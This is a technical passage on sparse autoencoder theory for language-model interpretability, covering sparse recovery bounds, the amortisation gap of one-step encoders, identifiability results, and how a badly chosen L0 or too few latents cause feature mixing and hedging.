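A sparse autoencoder's code for an input is its list of activations, nearly all of them zero. Three limits could stop this code from showing which features are present. There may be too few distinct codes for the variety of inputs. The encoder may fail to find the right code even when the decoder directions match the features exactly. Or training may produce a dictionary that doesn't match the features. Counting the possible codes rules out the first limit at the sizes researchers use, and most of the theory concerns the other two.

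### Counting the active sets

The latents that are active on an input form its active set. If exactly $k$ of $h$ latents are active, the number of possible active sets is

$$\binom{h}{k} = \frac{h!}{k!\,(h-k)!}$$

The base-2 logarithm of this number gives the bits of information it takes to specify one active set.

| Active latents ($k$) | Bits at $h = 32{,}768$ | Bits at $h = 65{,}536$ |
|---|---|---|
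| 1 | 15 | 16 |
| 3 | 42 | 45 |
| 50 | 536 | 586 |
| 100 | 975 | 1,075 |
| 200 | 1,754 | 1,954 |

Doubling the width adds about one bit per active latent. Doubling $k$ from 50 to 100 adds far more, 439 bits at the smaller width. With $k$ fixed at 50, the dictionary would have to be about 440 times wider to gain as much.

Very few active latents are enough to tell inputs apart. Numbering ten billion tokens takes 33 bits, so three active latents could give each token its own active set. The activations carry further information. For example, recording 50 activations at four bits each would add 200 bits.

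A distinct code can still give a poor reconstruction. For a fixed set of $k$ active latents, changing the activations moves the reconstruction only within a $k$-dimensional slice of the $d$-dimensional space, and the autoencoder can only approximate a vector that lies outside every such slice. A distinct code can also be meaningless, as in the earlier case of an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$.

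### Recovering the active set

Suppose that the dictionary is right and that an activation vector is an exact sum of $k$ of its directions. How easily one can work out which $k$ depends on how much the directions overlap. The classical measure is the coherence, which is the largest overlap between any two directions of length one:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} \lvert \mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{f}_j \rvert$$

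A standard algorithm for the task is orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the direction with the largest dot product with the vector, ignoring sign, and fits the strengths of all the directions picked so far. It then subtracts the result and repeats the process on the remainder. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, gave a condition under which this algorithm finds the right code, as does a second method that minimises the sum of the absolute strengths. Wang and Shim (2011), in *A Simple Proof of the Mutual Incoherence Condition for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, give a short proof that the algorithm always succeeds if $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$, or equivalently

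$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

The condition comes from comparing two worst cases. Let the strongest feature present have strength 1. The other $k-1$ features can lower its dot product with the vector to $1 - (k-1)\mu$ at worst, while all $k$ together can raise the dot product of an absent feature to at most $k\mu$. If the first value is larger, the algorithm picks a feature that is present. The remainder is a sum of the same $k$ directions, so the argument applies again at the next step.

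The synthetic data in SynthSAEBench has an overlap of 0.15, which makes the right-hand side 3.83. With three features present, the two worst cases are 0.70 and 0.45, so the algorithm picks correctly. With four, they are 0.55 and 0.60, so it may pick incorrectly. The guarantee therefore holds only up to $k = 3$.

Wang and Shim also show that no algorithm can guarantee more from $\mu$ alone. To see why, let $k = 2$ and take four directions in three dimensions, $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$, $(1,1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,1)$, each divided by $\sqrt{3}$. Every pair has an overlap of $1/3$ in absolute value, so $\mu = 1/3$. The first two add up to the same vector as the last two, so it is impossible to tell from the sum alone which pair is present.

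This guarantee cannot cover the values of $k$ that researchers normally use. For $k = 50$, every overlap would have to be below 0.0101. The Welch bound, a result from coding theory, puts a floor under the coherence of any dictionary:

$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{h-d}{d\,(h-1)}}$$

For 32,768 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the floor is 0.036, so even the best possible arrangement would have a guarantee only up to $k = 14$.

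Sparse recovery usually works well beyond this point, because the bound has to cover the worst input for the worst dictionary with a given $\mu$. The most similar pair of directions sets $\mu$ for the whole dictionary, and the calculation assumes that every active feature interferes by that maximum amount and with the same sign. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.036, with either sign, so much of the interference cancels. Fifty features of equal strength typically change an absent feature's dot product by about $\sqrt{50} \times 0.036 = 0.26$, while the worst-case formula with $\mu = 0.15$ allows for 7.5.

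Tropp loosened the bound with cumulative coherence, which adds up a direction's largest overlaps instead of multiplying the largest one by $k$. The bound also loosens when features have unequal strengths, because a strong feature is easy to identify and subtract before the search for weaker ones. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* (Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen, 2014) showed that the condition approaches $\mu < 1/k$ when the strengths fall off steeply. At an overlap of 0.15, this raises the limit from three features to six.

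Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a much more generous estimate. Its usual condition is

$$d \geq C\,k \ln\frac{h}{k}$$

where the constant $C$ depends on the method and on how strong a guarantee one wants. The condition applies to dictionaries with the restricted isometry property, which means that the squared length of any sum of a few directions stays close to the sum of their squared strengths. Two different sparse codes then cannot produce the same vector. Random directions have this property with high probability if $d$ is large enough.

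With 32,768 latents, $k \ln(h/k)$ is 324 for $k = 50$ and 1,020 for $k = 200$. Recovering 50 active features from the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small therefore looks feasible, while 200 is probably too many for standard methods. $k$ matters much more than width, as it does in the count of active sets. Doubling the width at $k = 50$ adds only 35 to the estimate, whereas doubling $k$ adds 255.

It is hard to know whether this estimate applies to a real dictionary. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees* (Ben-Haim et al., 2010) notes that checking the restricted isometry property is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Coherence is easy to compute for any dictionary, so people still use it despite its weaker guarantees. Features in a language model also probably differ from random directions, because features for related concepts, such as two breeds of dog, may point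 in similar directions.

### The cost of encoding in one step

Orthogonal matching pursuit removes the effect of each feature it finds before looking for the next. A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes all its pre-activations at once, so it cannot correct them in this way. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls this amortised inference, because the encoder applies one learned function to every input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the code the encoder produces and the best sparse code for the same input. The gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

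An idealised calculation suggests that a TopK encoder can miss many of the features its dictionary can represent. In this calculation, the dictionary has 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, and 50 features are present at strength 1. Each encoder direction is a copy of its decoder direction, and TopK keeps the 50 largest pre-activations. The pre-activations of present features scatter around 1 and those of absent features around 0, both with a standard deviation of about 0.25. An absent feature rarely gets a high value, but there are more than 32,000 of them, so about 14 end up among the top 50. The code therefore contains only about 36 of the 50 correct latents, even though the dictionary is perfect and compressed sensing suggests that a slower method could find them all.

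*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-step encoder always has some amortisation gap when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be present together. For example, suppose three features lie in a plane at angles of 120 degrees, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5, and the encoder copies their directions. A feature present alone at strength 1 gives pre-activations of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the code is exactly right. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, each lowers the other's pre-activation by 0.5, so the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0).

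Different encoder weights cannot fix this for every input. For latent 1 to have the right activation whether or not feature 2 is present, feature 2 must contribute exactly zero to latent 1's pre-activation. The same holds for every other pair, so each latent would have to respond only to its own feature. That requires as many independent encoder directions as there are features, and a space of $d$ dimensions contains only $d$. O'Neill and colleagues wrote the proof for ReLU, but this step also works for TopK and JumpReLU because both leave the values they keep unchanged.

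The theorem is another worst-case result, since it requires exact strengths for every possible combination of features. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that it does not conflict with earlier proofs that an encoder close to the true dictionary finds the right active set on most random inputs. They measured the gap using 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features present at a time. Their MCC is the correlation between activations and true feature strengths, so it tests the codes, unlike the version that compares directions. With the true dictionary supplied, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and optimising the code separately for each input scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the standard autoencoder by more than 10% on the codes and by about 10% on the directions. A poor encoder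 can therefore lead to a worse dictionary, because training fits the decoder to the encoder's inaccurate codes.

O'Neill and colleagues got mixed results on GPT-2 small, where they trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on 406 million tokens. The encoder with the hidden layer had a reconstruction error of 0.055 with 31 active latents, compared with 0.061 with 36 for the standard encoder. It had twice as many dead latents, but its median score for automated interpretation was 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the standard encoder. Sparse coding scored no better than the standard encoder on interpretation, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to poor tuning. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU, and the features in most of their synthetic data were independent and equally common.

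### Whether training finds the features

A better encoder helps only if training can also find the right dictionary. Three theoretical papers from 2025 study this under different assumptions.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that features occur independently, each absent with the same probability, and that the activation vector is exactly their sum. The autoencoder has at least as many latents as features, no offsets, no sparsity penalty, and an encoder that is the transpose of its decoder. They also assume that features sharing dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Under these conditions, they prove that the true feature directions minimise the reconstruction error, although the latents' activations may still be wrong.

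In one example of feature shrinking, feature 1 has a dimension to itself and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along another. True strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 give activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Feature 2, the strongest, now appears weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 has disappeared. No encoder could have recovered the true strengths from the network's vector, because feature 2 at 0.2 with feature 3 absent produces the same vector.

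The example of feature vanishing uses three directions at 120 degrees. Feature strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give activations of 0.3, 0 and 0. Because the three directions add up to zero, subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the vector unchanged, so an iterative method could find the code (0.4, 0.2, 0). That code still loses the third feature. The one-step encoder causes the rest of the loss by reducing 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.

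Neither problem arises when only one feature is present. Cui and colleagues prove that the autoencoder recovers every feature and its strength as each feature's probability of being absent approaches 1. This solution is also unique if there are exactly as many latents as features. Features can each be rare even when inputs are far from this limit. With 32,768 independent features and an average of 50 present, each feature is absent from 99.85% of inputs, but the chance that an input contains at most one feature is about 1 in $10^{20}$. Real activation vectors are probably nowhere near the limit. In synthetic data with 200 features, Cui and colleagues found that latents responded to fewer features on average as the features became rarer, which suggests that recovery improves gradually before the limit.

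Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several features per input and do not assume that anyone knows how many features exist. They ask when the data determine the dictionary. Their main conditions are:

- Each input contains at most $s$ features, where $s$ does not grow with the total number of features $F$.
- Strengths are never negative, and a feature that is present has a substantial strength on average.
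- Different feature directions are almost at right angles.
- Among the inputs that contain a feature, the share that also contain any other given feature is far below $1/\sqrt{F}$.

If these conditions hold, any other dictionary that satisfies them and fits the same data contains nearly the same directions, apart from their order and length, or splits some of them into several pieces. Adding the pieces with positive weights approximately restores the original direction. The true dictionary is therefore the smallest one that fits the data and satisfies the conditions. An autoencoder that fits the data perfectly could still split "country" among several latents, but it could not permanently blend "country" with "noun" unless its codes broke one of the conditions.

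Language almost certainly violates the last condition. For 32,768 features, $1/\sqrt{F}$ is about 0.0055, so a feature could be present on at most about one in 180 of the inputs containing any other feature. But "country" is present nearly every time "Canada" is. A common feature would violate the condition even if it were independent of all the others. If "noun" is present on a fifth of all tokens, it will be present on about a fifth of the inputs containing any independent feature. Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on 256 synthetic features in 48 dimensions, where $1/\sqrt{F}$ is 0.0625. The share of features that their training method recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached this value.

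One method adjusts each latent's offset so that the latent fires on a chosen share of inputs. A simplified version provably finds every feature when the feature directions are random and the features are similarly common. A latent learns a feature best if it fires somewhat more often than the feature occurs. For a feature present on one input in 10,000, with enough dimensions, the suitable firing rate is roughly between one input in 10,000 and one in 100. Sparsity that is too strong or too weak for a feature's frequency can therefore prevent a latent from learning it.

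With three equally strong features per input and latents that fire on 1% of inputs, the proof requires about a million latents per feature. In the experiments, fewer than three per feature were enough. The proof assumes that latents learn independently. In ordinary training, once one latent has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the reconstruction error, so the other latents learn something else.

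Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, let the encoder and decoder differ, as they do in most real designs. To make the analysis tractable, they replace the loss with a sum of the errors on inputs that each contain a single feature. If each feature is present with probability $p$, the approximation is off by at most $F^2 C p^2$, where $C$ is the largest squared error on any input. At $p = 1/F$, or one feature per input on average, this bound equals $C$ and is uninformative, so the approximation is reliable only when features are rarer than that.

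The first result is that a loss of zero does not identify the features, because many dictionaries can reach it. The autoencoder only has to rebuild each feature correctly when that feature appears alone. The earlier dictionary of French and cooking mixtures does this, and only a limit of one active latent per input would exclude it.

Training can also stop at a worse solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features at right angles, two latents, and at most one latent active per input. Latent 1 fires on both features and has the decoder direction $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$, while latent 2 is dead. The autoencoder reconstructs both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ as $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$, with a squared error of 0.5 each and a total loss of 1. Giving each feature its own latent would reduce the loss to 0, but no change to the decoder alone reduces the loss, and no small change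 to the encoder alone does either. Tang and colleagues call such a point a spurious partial minimum.

Even turning latent 1 all the way towards the first feature would not lower the loss, because the error on that feature would fall to 0 but the error on the other would rise to 1. The loss can fall only if latent 2 starts to fire, which is another reason to revive dead latents. On Llama 3.1 8B, Tang and colleagues found that resetting dead latents during training lowered the final loss.

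They prove that spurious partial minima are common. If each latent responds to its own group of features, some group has more than one member, and an encoder can produce this pattern, then a spurious partial minimum exists with the same pattern. The theorem does not give the probability that training will stop at such a minimum. At a partial minimum, neither the encoder nor the decoder can be improved alone, but ordinary training changes both together.

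Their synthetic test gives some idea of how often training goes wrong. It has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is present in 1% of inputs, so an input contains about ten on average, far more than the theory allows. A TopK autoencoder with 16,000 latents still recovered 84.9% of the features with a cosine similarity above 0.95, and BatchTopK recovered 84.8%. The ReLU and JumpReLU versions recovered none. Their average best similarities were 0.21 and 0.24, not much above the roughly 0.15 that 16,000 random directions would reach, so poor training settings are a more likely explanation than spurious minima.

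All three analyses also assume that an activation vector is exactly a sum of feature directions. Curved features, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, break this assumption. The recovery proof by Cui and colleagues also requires that features never overlap positively, a condition that would not hold if related concepts had similar directions. The high recovery rate for TopK shows that an autoencoder can still find most features when a theorem's conditions aren't met, but the test didn't include curved features or the strong correlations found in language.

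## What happens to features when too few latents may fire?

Makhzani and Frey saw an early version of the problem in 2013, when they trained k-sparse autoencoders, which let only $k$ hidden units fire per input, on images of handwritten digits. With a large $k$, the units learned small local patterns that were too primitive to help a classifier tell digits apart. With a smaller $k$, they learned longer pen strokes and classification improved. When $k$ was too small, each active unit had to account for a large share of the image, so the units learned patterns that covered much of a digit instead of separate parts.

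Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector has correct parts, unlike a digit, which has no single correct list of strokes. A small $k$ could therefore lead an autoencoder to learn the wrong parts. The autoencoder could instead learn the correct directions and leave out the weakest features on each input, but a calculation with two features shows why training does not stop at that solution.

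### Why a latent tilts towards a second feature

In a simple case, two features have directions $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$ at right angles, and each has strength 1 when present. Feature 1 appears alone with probability $P_1$, feature 2 appears alone with probability $P_2$, and they appear together with probability $P_{12}$. The autoencoder has two latents but may fire only one per input. It has no offsets, and each latent has a unit-length direction $\mathbf{l}$, which it uses for both encoding and decoding. The active latent therefore reconstructs the input $\mathbf{x}$ as $(\mathbf{l} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{l}$, with a squared error of $\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 - (\mathbf{l} \cdot \mathbf{x})^2$.

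If the latents point along $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$, the autoencoder reconstructs either feature perfectly when it appears alone. When both are present, it misses one of them, which gives an error of 1, so the average error is $P_{12}$.

Now tilt the first latent by an angle $\theta$ towards feature 2 and leave the second latent where it is:

$$\mathbf{l}_1 = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{f}_1 + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{f}_2$$

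When both features are present, the first latent has a dot product of $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$ with the input. This is more than 1, the value for the second latent, so the first latent fires. The error on these inputs is $2 - (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 = 1 - \sin 2\theta$. On inputs with only feature 1, the tilt causes an error of $\sin^2\theta$. The second latent still handles feature 2 alone without error, so the average is

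$$E(\theta) = P_1 \sin^2\theta + P_{12}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best angle:

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2P_{12}}{P_1}$$

Suppose each feature appears alone on 30% of inputs and both appear together on 10%. The best angle is then about 17 degrees.

| Input | Share of inputs | Error without tilt | Error with tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 0.3 | 0 | 0.084 |
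| Feature 2 alone | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both features | 0.1 | 1 | 0.445 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.100 | 0.070 |

The tilted latent points along $\mathbf{f}_1 + 0.3\,\mathbf{f}_2$. It has the same form as the earlier example of a latent that is not disentangled, the blend of "country" and "North America". But training minimizes only the loss, and here the tilted latent gives a lower loss than a disentangled one would.

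Some tilt always lowers the average error, however rarely the features occur together, because for small angles the error it adds grows with the square of the angle, while the error it removes grows in proportion to the angle. In the example, a tilt of one degree adds about 0.00009 to the error on inputs with feature 1 alone and removes about 0.0035 from the error on inputs with both features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a result of this kind in Theorem F.1 of *Sparse but Wrong*. They too fix the second latent at $\mathbf{f}_2$ and let the first one rotate. In their numerical example, feature 1 appears alone on 40% of inputs, both features appear on another 40%, and feature 2 never appears alone. The correct directions give an error of 0.4, while rotating the first latent to a mixture of 60% feature 1 and 40% feature 2 lowers it to 0.154. A dictionary with one latent along $\mathbf{f}_1$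 and the other along $\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$ would have zero error. No latent would then represent feature 2 by itself, much as Makhzani and Frey's units stopped representing single strokes.

Theorem F.2 extends the argument to any number of features at right angles and any $k$, with the TopK rule. Suppose that on some inputs latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is also present, but latent $j$ misses the cut. If we tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, the error changes at a rate of

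$$-2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

where $A$ is the event just described and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. The rate is negative, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum. An autoencoder that starts with exactly the right directions will move away from them.

A limit of $k$ active latents is too low for any input that contains more than $k$ features. With TopK, this can happen even if $k$ equals the true L0, because the true L0 is an average across inputs. If five independent features are each present on 40% of inputs, the true L0 is two, but 32% of inputs contain three or more features and 34% contain fewer than two. TopK with $k = 2$ allows too few active latents for the first group and too many for the second. BatchTopK can avoid both problems by letting the number of active latents vary between inputs.

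### Training with slightly too few latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect with five features at right angles in 20 dimensions, each present on 40% of inputs. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. BatchTopK accepts fractional values of $k$, so they could compare an L0 of 2, the true value, with an L0 of 1.8.

With an average of 2 latents allowed to fire, the autoencoder learned all five features exactly. The run at 1.8 started from the correct solution, so any error had to come from training rather than an unlucky start. The latents for features 1 to 4 all acquired a positive component of feature 0, which was correlated with each of those features. They acquired no component of one another's features, which were uncorrelated.

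When the correlation was −0.4, the same four latents acquired a negative component of feature 0. This may matter more in practice, because most pairs of concepts in language rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative component of "Harry Potter". Steering a model with this latent would push it away from Harry Potter as well as towards French poetry, and the reverse of a feature's direction may not represent anything in the model.

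The mixing grew steadily as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, they could no longer measure it systematically because the latents bore so little resemblance to the features. Mixing also occurred when the feature directions overlapped slightly instead of being at right angles. In that case, an L0 of 1.9 produced the same pattern with more noise.

### Independent features

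Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the correlation between features from −0.5 to 0.5 with L0 fixed at 1.8. The mixing had the same sign as the correlation and grew with its magnitude, and there was no mixing at zero correlation.

The two-feature calculation does not predict this, because it gives a positive tilt whenever two features appear together, even if they are independent. The features in the table are negatively correlated. Each is present on 40% of inputs, so they would coincide on 16% of inputs if they were independent, but they coincide on only 10%. Feature strengths are positive, so the rate in Theorem F.2 is always negative, which favours a positive component. This contradicts Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's suggestion that the direction of the tilt reverses for anti-correlated features.

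The likely explanation is the offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, which the trained autoencoders have but the theorems leave out. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two independent features, present on 25% and 20% of inputs. The latent learned the first feature without mixing in the second, and the offset added the second to every reconstruction at a strength of 0.2, its average across inputs.

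The same reasoning applies when latent 2 exists but sometimes fails to fire. Let $r$ be the amount of feature 2 missing from the reconstruction on a given input. The offset can supply the average of $r$ over the inputs on which latent 1 is silent. Latent 1 then lowers the error most by adding the difference on the inputs where it fires, which is roughly

$$c \approx \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{latent 1 fires}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{latent 1 silent}]$$

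If an average of 0.10 of feature 2 is missing whether or not latent 1 fires, the offset supplies it and latent 1 gains no component of feature 2. If 0.15 is missing when latent 1 fires and 0.05 when it does not, latent 1 gains a component of about 0.10. If the two numbers are swapped, the component is about −0.10, because the offset adds too much of feature 2 to the inputs with feature 1 and latent 1 must subtract some. These signs match those in the experiment.

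It also suggests that the activation rule matters. BatchTopK works approximately like one threshold for all inputs, so a latent stays off when its own feature is weak, regardless of which other features are present. For independent features, $r$ is then the same on average whether or not latent 1 fires. Under TopK, a latent stays off because other latents on the same input are stronger. More of feature 2 will be missing when latent 1 fires, so TopK would probably mix even independent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to carry over to TopK but did not test this.

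So too small an L0 does not corrupt every dictionary. With BatchTopK it requires correlated features, which a language model almost certainly has.

### Fifty features, and the plots that favour the wrong dictionary

A larger experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* used 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions, with 50 latents. The most common feature was about seven times as frequent as the rarest, and every feature had some random correlation, positive or negative, with the others. The true L0 was 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with L0s of 5, 11 and 18.

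At 11, the autoencoder again recovered every feature. At 5, all 50 latents contained components of other features, and the latents for common features were the most mixed. The two-feature calculation would suggest this, since common features more often fire together with others, which is when mixing is rewarded.

Next they built an autoencoder by hand with the 50 correct directions in its encoder and decoder, limited it to an L0 of 5, and compared it with the trained one on 100,000 samples. The trained autoencoder, with its mixed latents, had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the hand-built one.

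The comparison slightly overstates the correct dictionary's error, because its offset was zero. A nonzero offset could have supplied the average of the missing features without changing any latent. But each input is missing around five features of strength near 1, spread over 50 possible features, so an offset would probably lower the error by less than 1, and the gap is 2.15.

A blog post on a similar experiment, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, reports the same reversal when L0 is only a little too low. The experiment used 20 features with a true L0 of about 5. Feature 0 was present on 35% of inputs, and each of the others was twice as likely to appear when feature 0 was present. With $k = 4$, an autoencoder with the correct directions had an error of 0.53, while one trained at that $k$ had an error of 0.42. The trained autoencoder had mixed feature 0 into all the other latents, so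 it had less need to use one of its four activations for feature 0.

These numbers are a reason to doubt the usual way of comparing designs, which is to plot reconstruction against sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made this plot for trained autoencoders and the correct dictionary on their 50-feature data, and the correct dictionary had higher error at every L0 below 11. At an L0 of 1, the trained autoencoder had clearly lower error, even though its latents had almost nothing to do with the features. A researcher who relied on this plot below the true L0 would therefore reject a method that found exactly the right features.

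Karvonen and colleagues considered a good curve of reconstruction error against L0 necessary but not sufficient for a good autoencoder. Below the true L0, it isn't even necessary. Readers also can't see the problem by following a single curve. Each point on it belongs to a different dictionary, but because the error rises smoothly as L0 falls, the autoencoder seems to be using the same dictionary more sparingly, giving up some accuracy for simplicity.

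This criticism applies only to comparisons below the true L0, and a design that reconstructs better there may still be the better design at a suitable L0. How much it affects published comparisons depends on the true L0 of real language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most public autoencoders have an L0 below that. A later section examines their evidence.

### When too many latents may fire

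A generous $k$ is not a safe choice, because the limit on active latents is also what rules out wrong dictionaries. Suppose two features at right angles never appear together, so one active latent is always enough, but the autoencoder may fire two. Consider latents with the directions $\mathbf{f}_1 - 0.3\,\mathbf{f}_2$ and $\mathbf{f}_2 - 0.3\,\mathbf{f}_1$. Activations of 1.10 and 0.33 rebuild feature 1 exactly:

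$$1.10\,(\mathbf{f}_1 - 0.3\,\mathbf{f}_2) + 0.33\,(\mathbf{f}_2 - 0.3\,\mathbf{f}_1) \approx \mathbf{f}_1$$

The same trick works for feature 2, and 0.3 could be almost any other fraction. All these dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, like the correct one, so minimizing that error doesn't lead training to the correct one. If only one latent could fire, the mixed directions would leave some error, unlike the correct ones.

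Training moves towards the wrong dictionary when L0 is too low, because that dictionary has a lower error than the right one. When L0 is too high, many dictionaries are equally good and training may stop at any of them. The mixing also differed in the 20-feature experiment. An autoencoder with $k = 4$ mixed feature 0 into every other latent, and lowering $k$ to 3 broke all the latents for the more common features, 1 to 10. At $k = 6$, a few latents were slightly wrong in no consistent way.

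Setting $k$ too high damaged the latents for rare features most, probably because surplus activations make up a larger share of their firings. If every latent fires on an extra 5% of inputs, half of the firings are wrong for a feature present on 5% of inputs, compared with one in eight for a feature present on 35%.

It is less clear whether setting L0 too low or too high does more harm overall. In the 50-feature experiment, many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, about 1.6 times the true value, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that too low a value is perhaps worse. But in the 20-feature experiment, most latents were broken at $k = 8$, which is also about 1.6 times the true L0.

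There is better evidence that a low L0 is harder to undo than a high one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 gradually over the first 25,000 training steps, then held it at the true value of 11 for another 5,000. Autoencoders that started at 20 ended with the correct features. Those that started at 2 still had many wrong latents, apparently because they had settled into a local minimum while L0 was low. When the right value is uncertain, it is therefore better to start with a high L0 and lower it.

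JumpReLU autoencoders needed less guidance on the same data. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the sparsity penalty, L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of settings instead of falling evenly. The average overlap between pairs of decoder directions was also lowest near an L0 of 11 for both JumpReLU and BatchTopK. Latents that contain some of the same feature overlap with one another, so this average can indicate mixing even when the true features are unknown.

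Other synthetic tests also show that too many active latents can make features harder to recover. Tang and colleagues varied $k$ for a TopK autoencoder and recovered 100% of the known features at $k = 32$, 94% at 64 and 87% at 128.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a much more extreme case with the older design, a ReLU with an L1 penalty. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, and an average input contained at most about eight of them. Across ten settings and 200 training runs, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the whole dictionary. The codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. Even in the best setting with 256 latents, about 115 latents fired on inputs that contained an average of six features, and the typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.73 with its closest latent. Training for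 twice as long raised that similarity by 0.002.

A stronger penalty did not reliably help. The strongest one tested should have made the codes sparsest, but it led to some of the densest codes and to worse directions than the next strongest penalty. The experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct almost perfectly with far too many active latents while having learned hardly any features. It does not prove that dense codes caused the failure, because L0 was a result of training and not a fixed limit.

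### Overlapping features and larger data sets

The experiments that recovered every feature at the true L0 used an easy setup, in which the features were linear directions at right angles to each other and there were exactly as many latents as features. If features overlap, the true L0 may not be enough to recover them all.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used data with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 features present per input. The autoencoders matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. (Matryoshka autoencoders also train smaller, nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own.) TopK autoencoders recovered nearly all the features in one of the two versions of the data.

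This test may have been too hard to be informative about L0. The compressed-sensing estimate $k \ln(h/k)$ from the previous section is about 101 here, roughly the number of dimensions, so an encoder would struggle to identify which features were present even with a perfect dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own test with overlapping features was easier, with 50 features in 40 dimensions, and the overlap between decoder directions was still lowest at roughly the true L0.

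The best L0 also depends on the autoencoder's width. Autoencoders with only 25 latents, trained on the 50-feature data, learned their cleanest latents at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present on average. Even those latents mixed features, because the dictionary was narrow.

On larger synthetic data, the effect of a low L0 depends on the measure. Chanin plotted the F1 score and the MCC against L0 for several designs. The MCC rose gently with L0 or levelled off, as expected if a low L0 mixes the decoder directions. F1, which depends on when latents fire, fell steadily as L0 rose for the standard L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and matching pursuit designs, and peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 for Matryoshka autoencoders. Chanin's explanation is that every firing without the feature lowers F1, while the MCC can stay high despite extra firings as long as the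 encoder can still distinguish the feature's presence from noise.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar trade-off in SynthSAEBench, where a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. A latent in a very sparse autoencoder can therefore be a fairly reliable sign that its feature is present and still add parts of other features to the reconstruction. Someone who only wants to detect a concept may prefer a lower L0 than someone who wants its direction. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features in the same benchmark, explained variance rose, but the latents became slightly worse at detecting features, as measured by F1.

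## What happens when there are fewer latents than features?

An autoencoder with too few latents can still mix features when its L0 is right, as the 25 latents trained on 50 features did in the previous section. If a feature has no latent of its own but is correlated with a feature that has one, part of it ends up in that feature's latent. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging and attribute it to the squared error, which is lower when a latent reconstructs two features imperfectly than when it reconstructs one perfectly and misses the other.

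### One latent and two features

Chanin and colleagues began with the smallest possible case, an autoencoder with one latent trained on data with two features at right angles in 50 dimensions. Each feature has strength 1 when present. Feature 1 appears on 25% of inputs in all four versions of the experiment, which differ in how often feature 2 appears with and without it.

| Relation between the features | Feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | Component of feature 2 in the latent | Does a stronger L1 penalty remove it? |
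|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | None | Nothing to remove |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | Positive | No |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Positive | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | Negative | No |

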